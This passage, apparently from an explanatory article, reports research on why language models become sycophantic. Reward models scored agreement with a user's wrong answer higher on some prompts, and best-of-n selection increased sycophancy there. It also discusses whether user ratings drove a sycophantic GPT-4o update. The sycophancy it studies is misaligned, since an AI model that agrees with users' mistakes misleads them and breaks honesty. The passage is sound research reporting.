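To measure the reward gap, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on the others.

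Shapira and colleagues also suggest that sycophancy should be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings fit this description, but the researchers present the idea only as a conjecture. They describe most earlier evidence on the causes of sycophancy as observational, and their own experiments did not use GPT-4o or OpenAI's user ratings.

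To settle the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the April update without the user ratings but with every other change, and compare the two versions on a sycophancy test. Neither of its statements mentions such a comparison. If the version without the ratings were still sycophantic, the cause would be one of the other changes or their combination.
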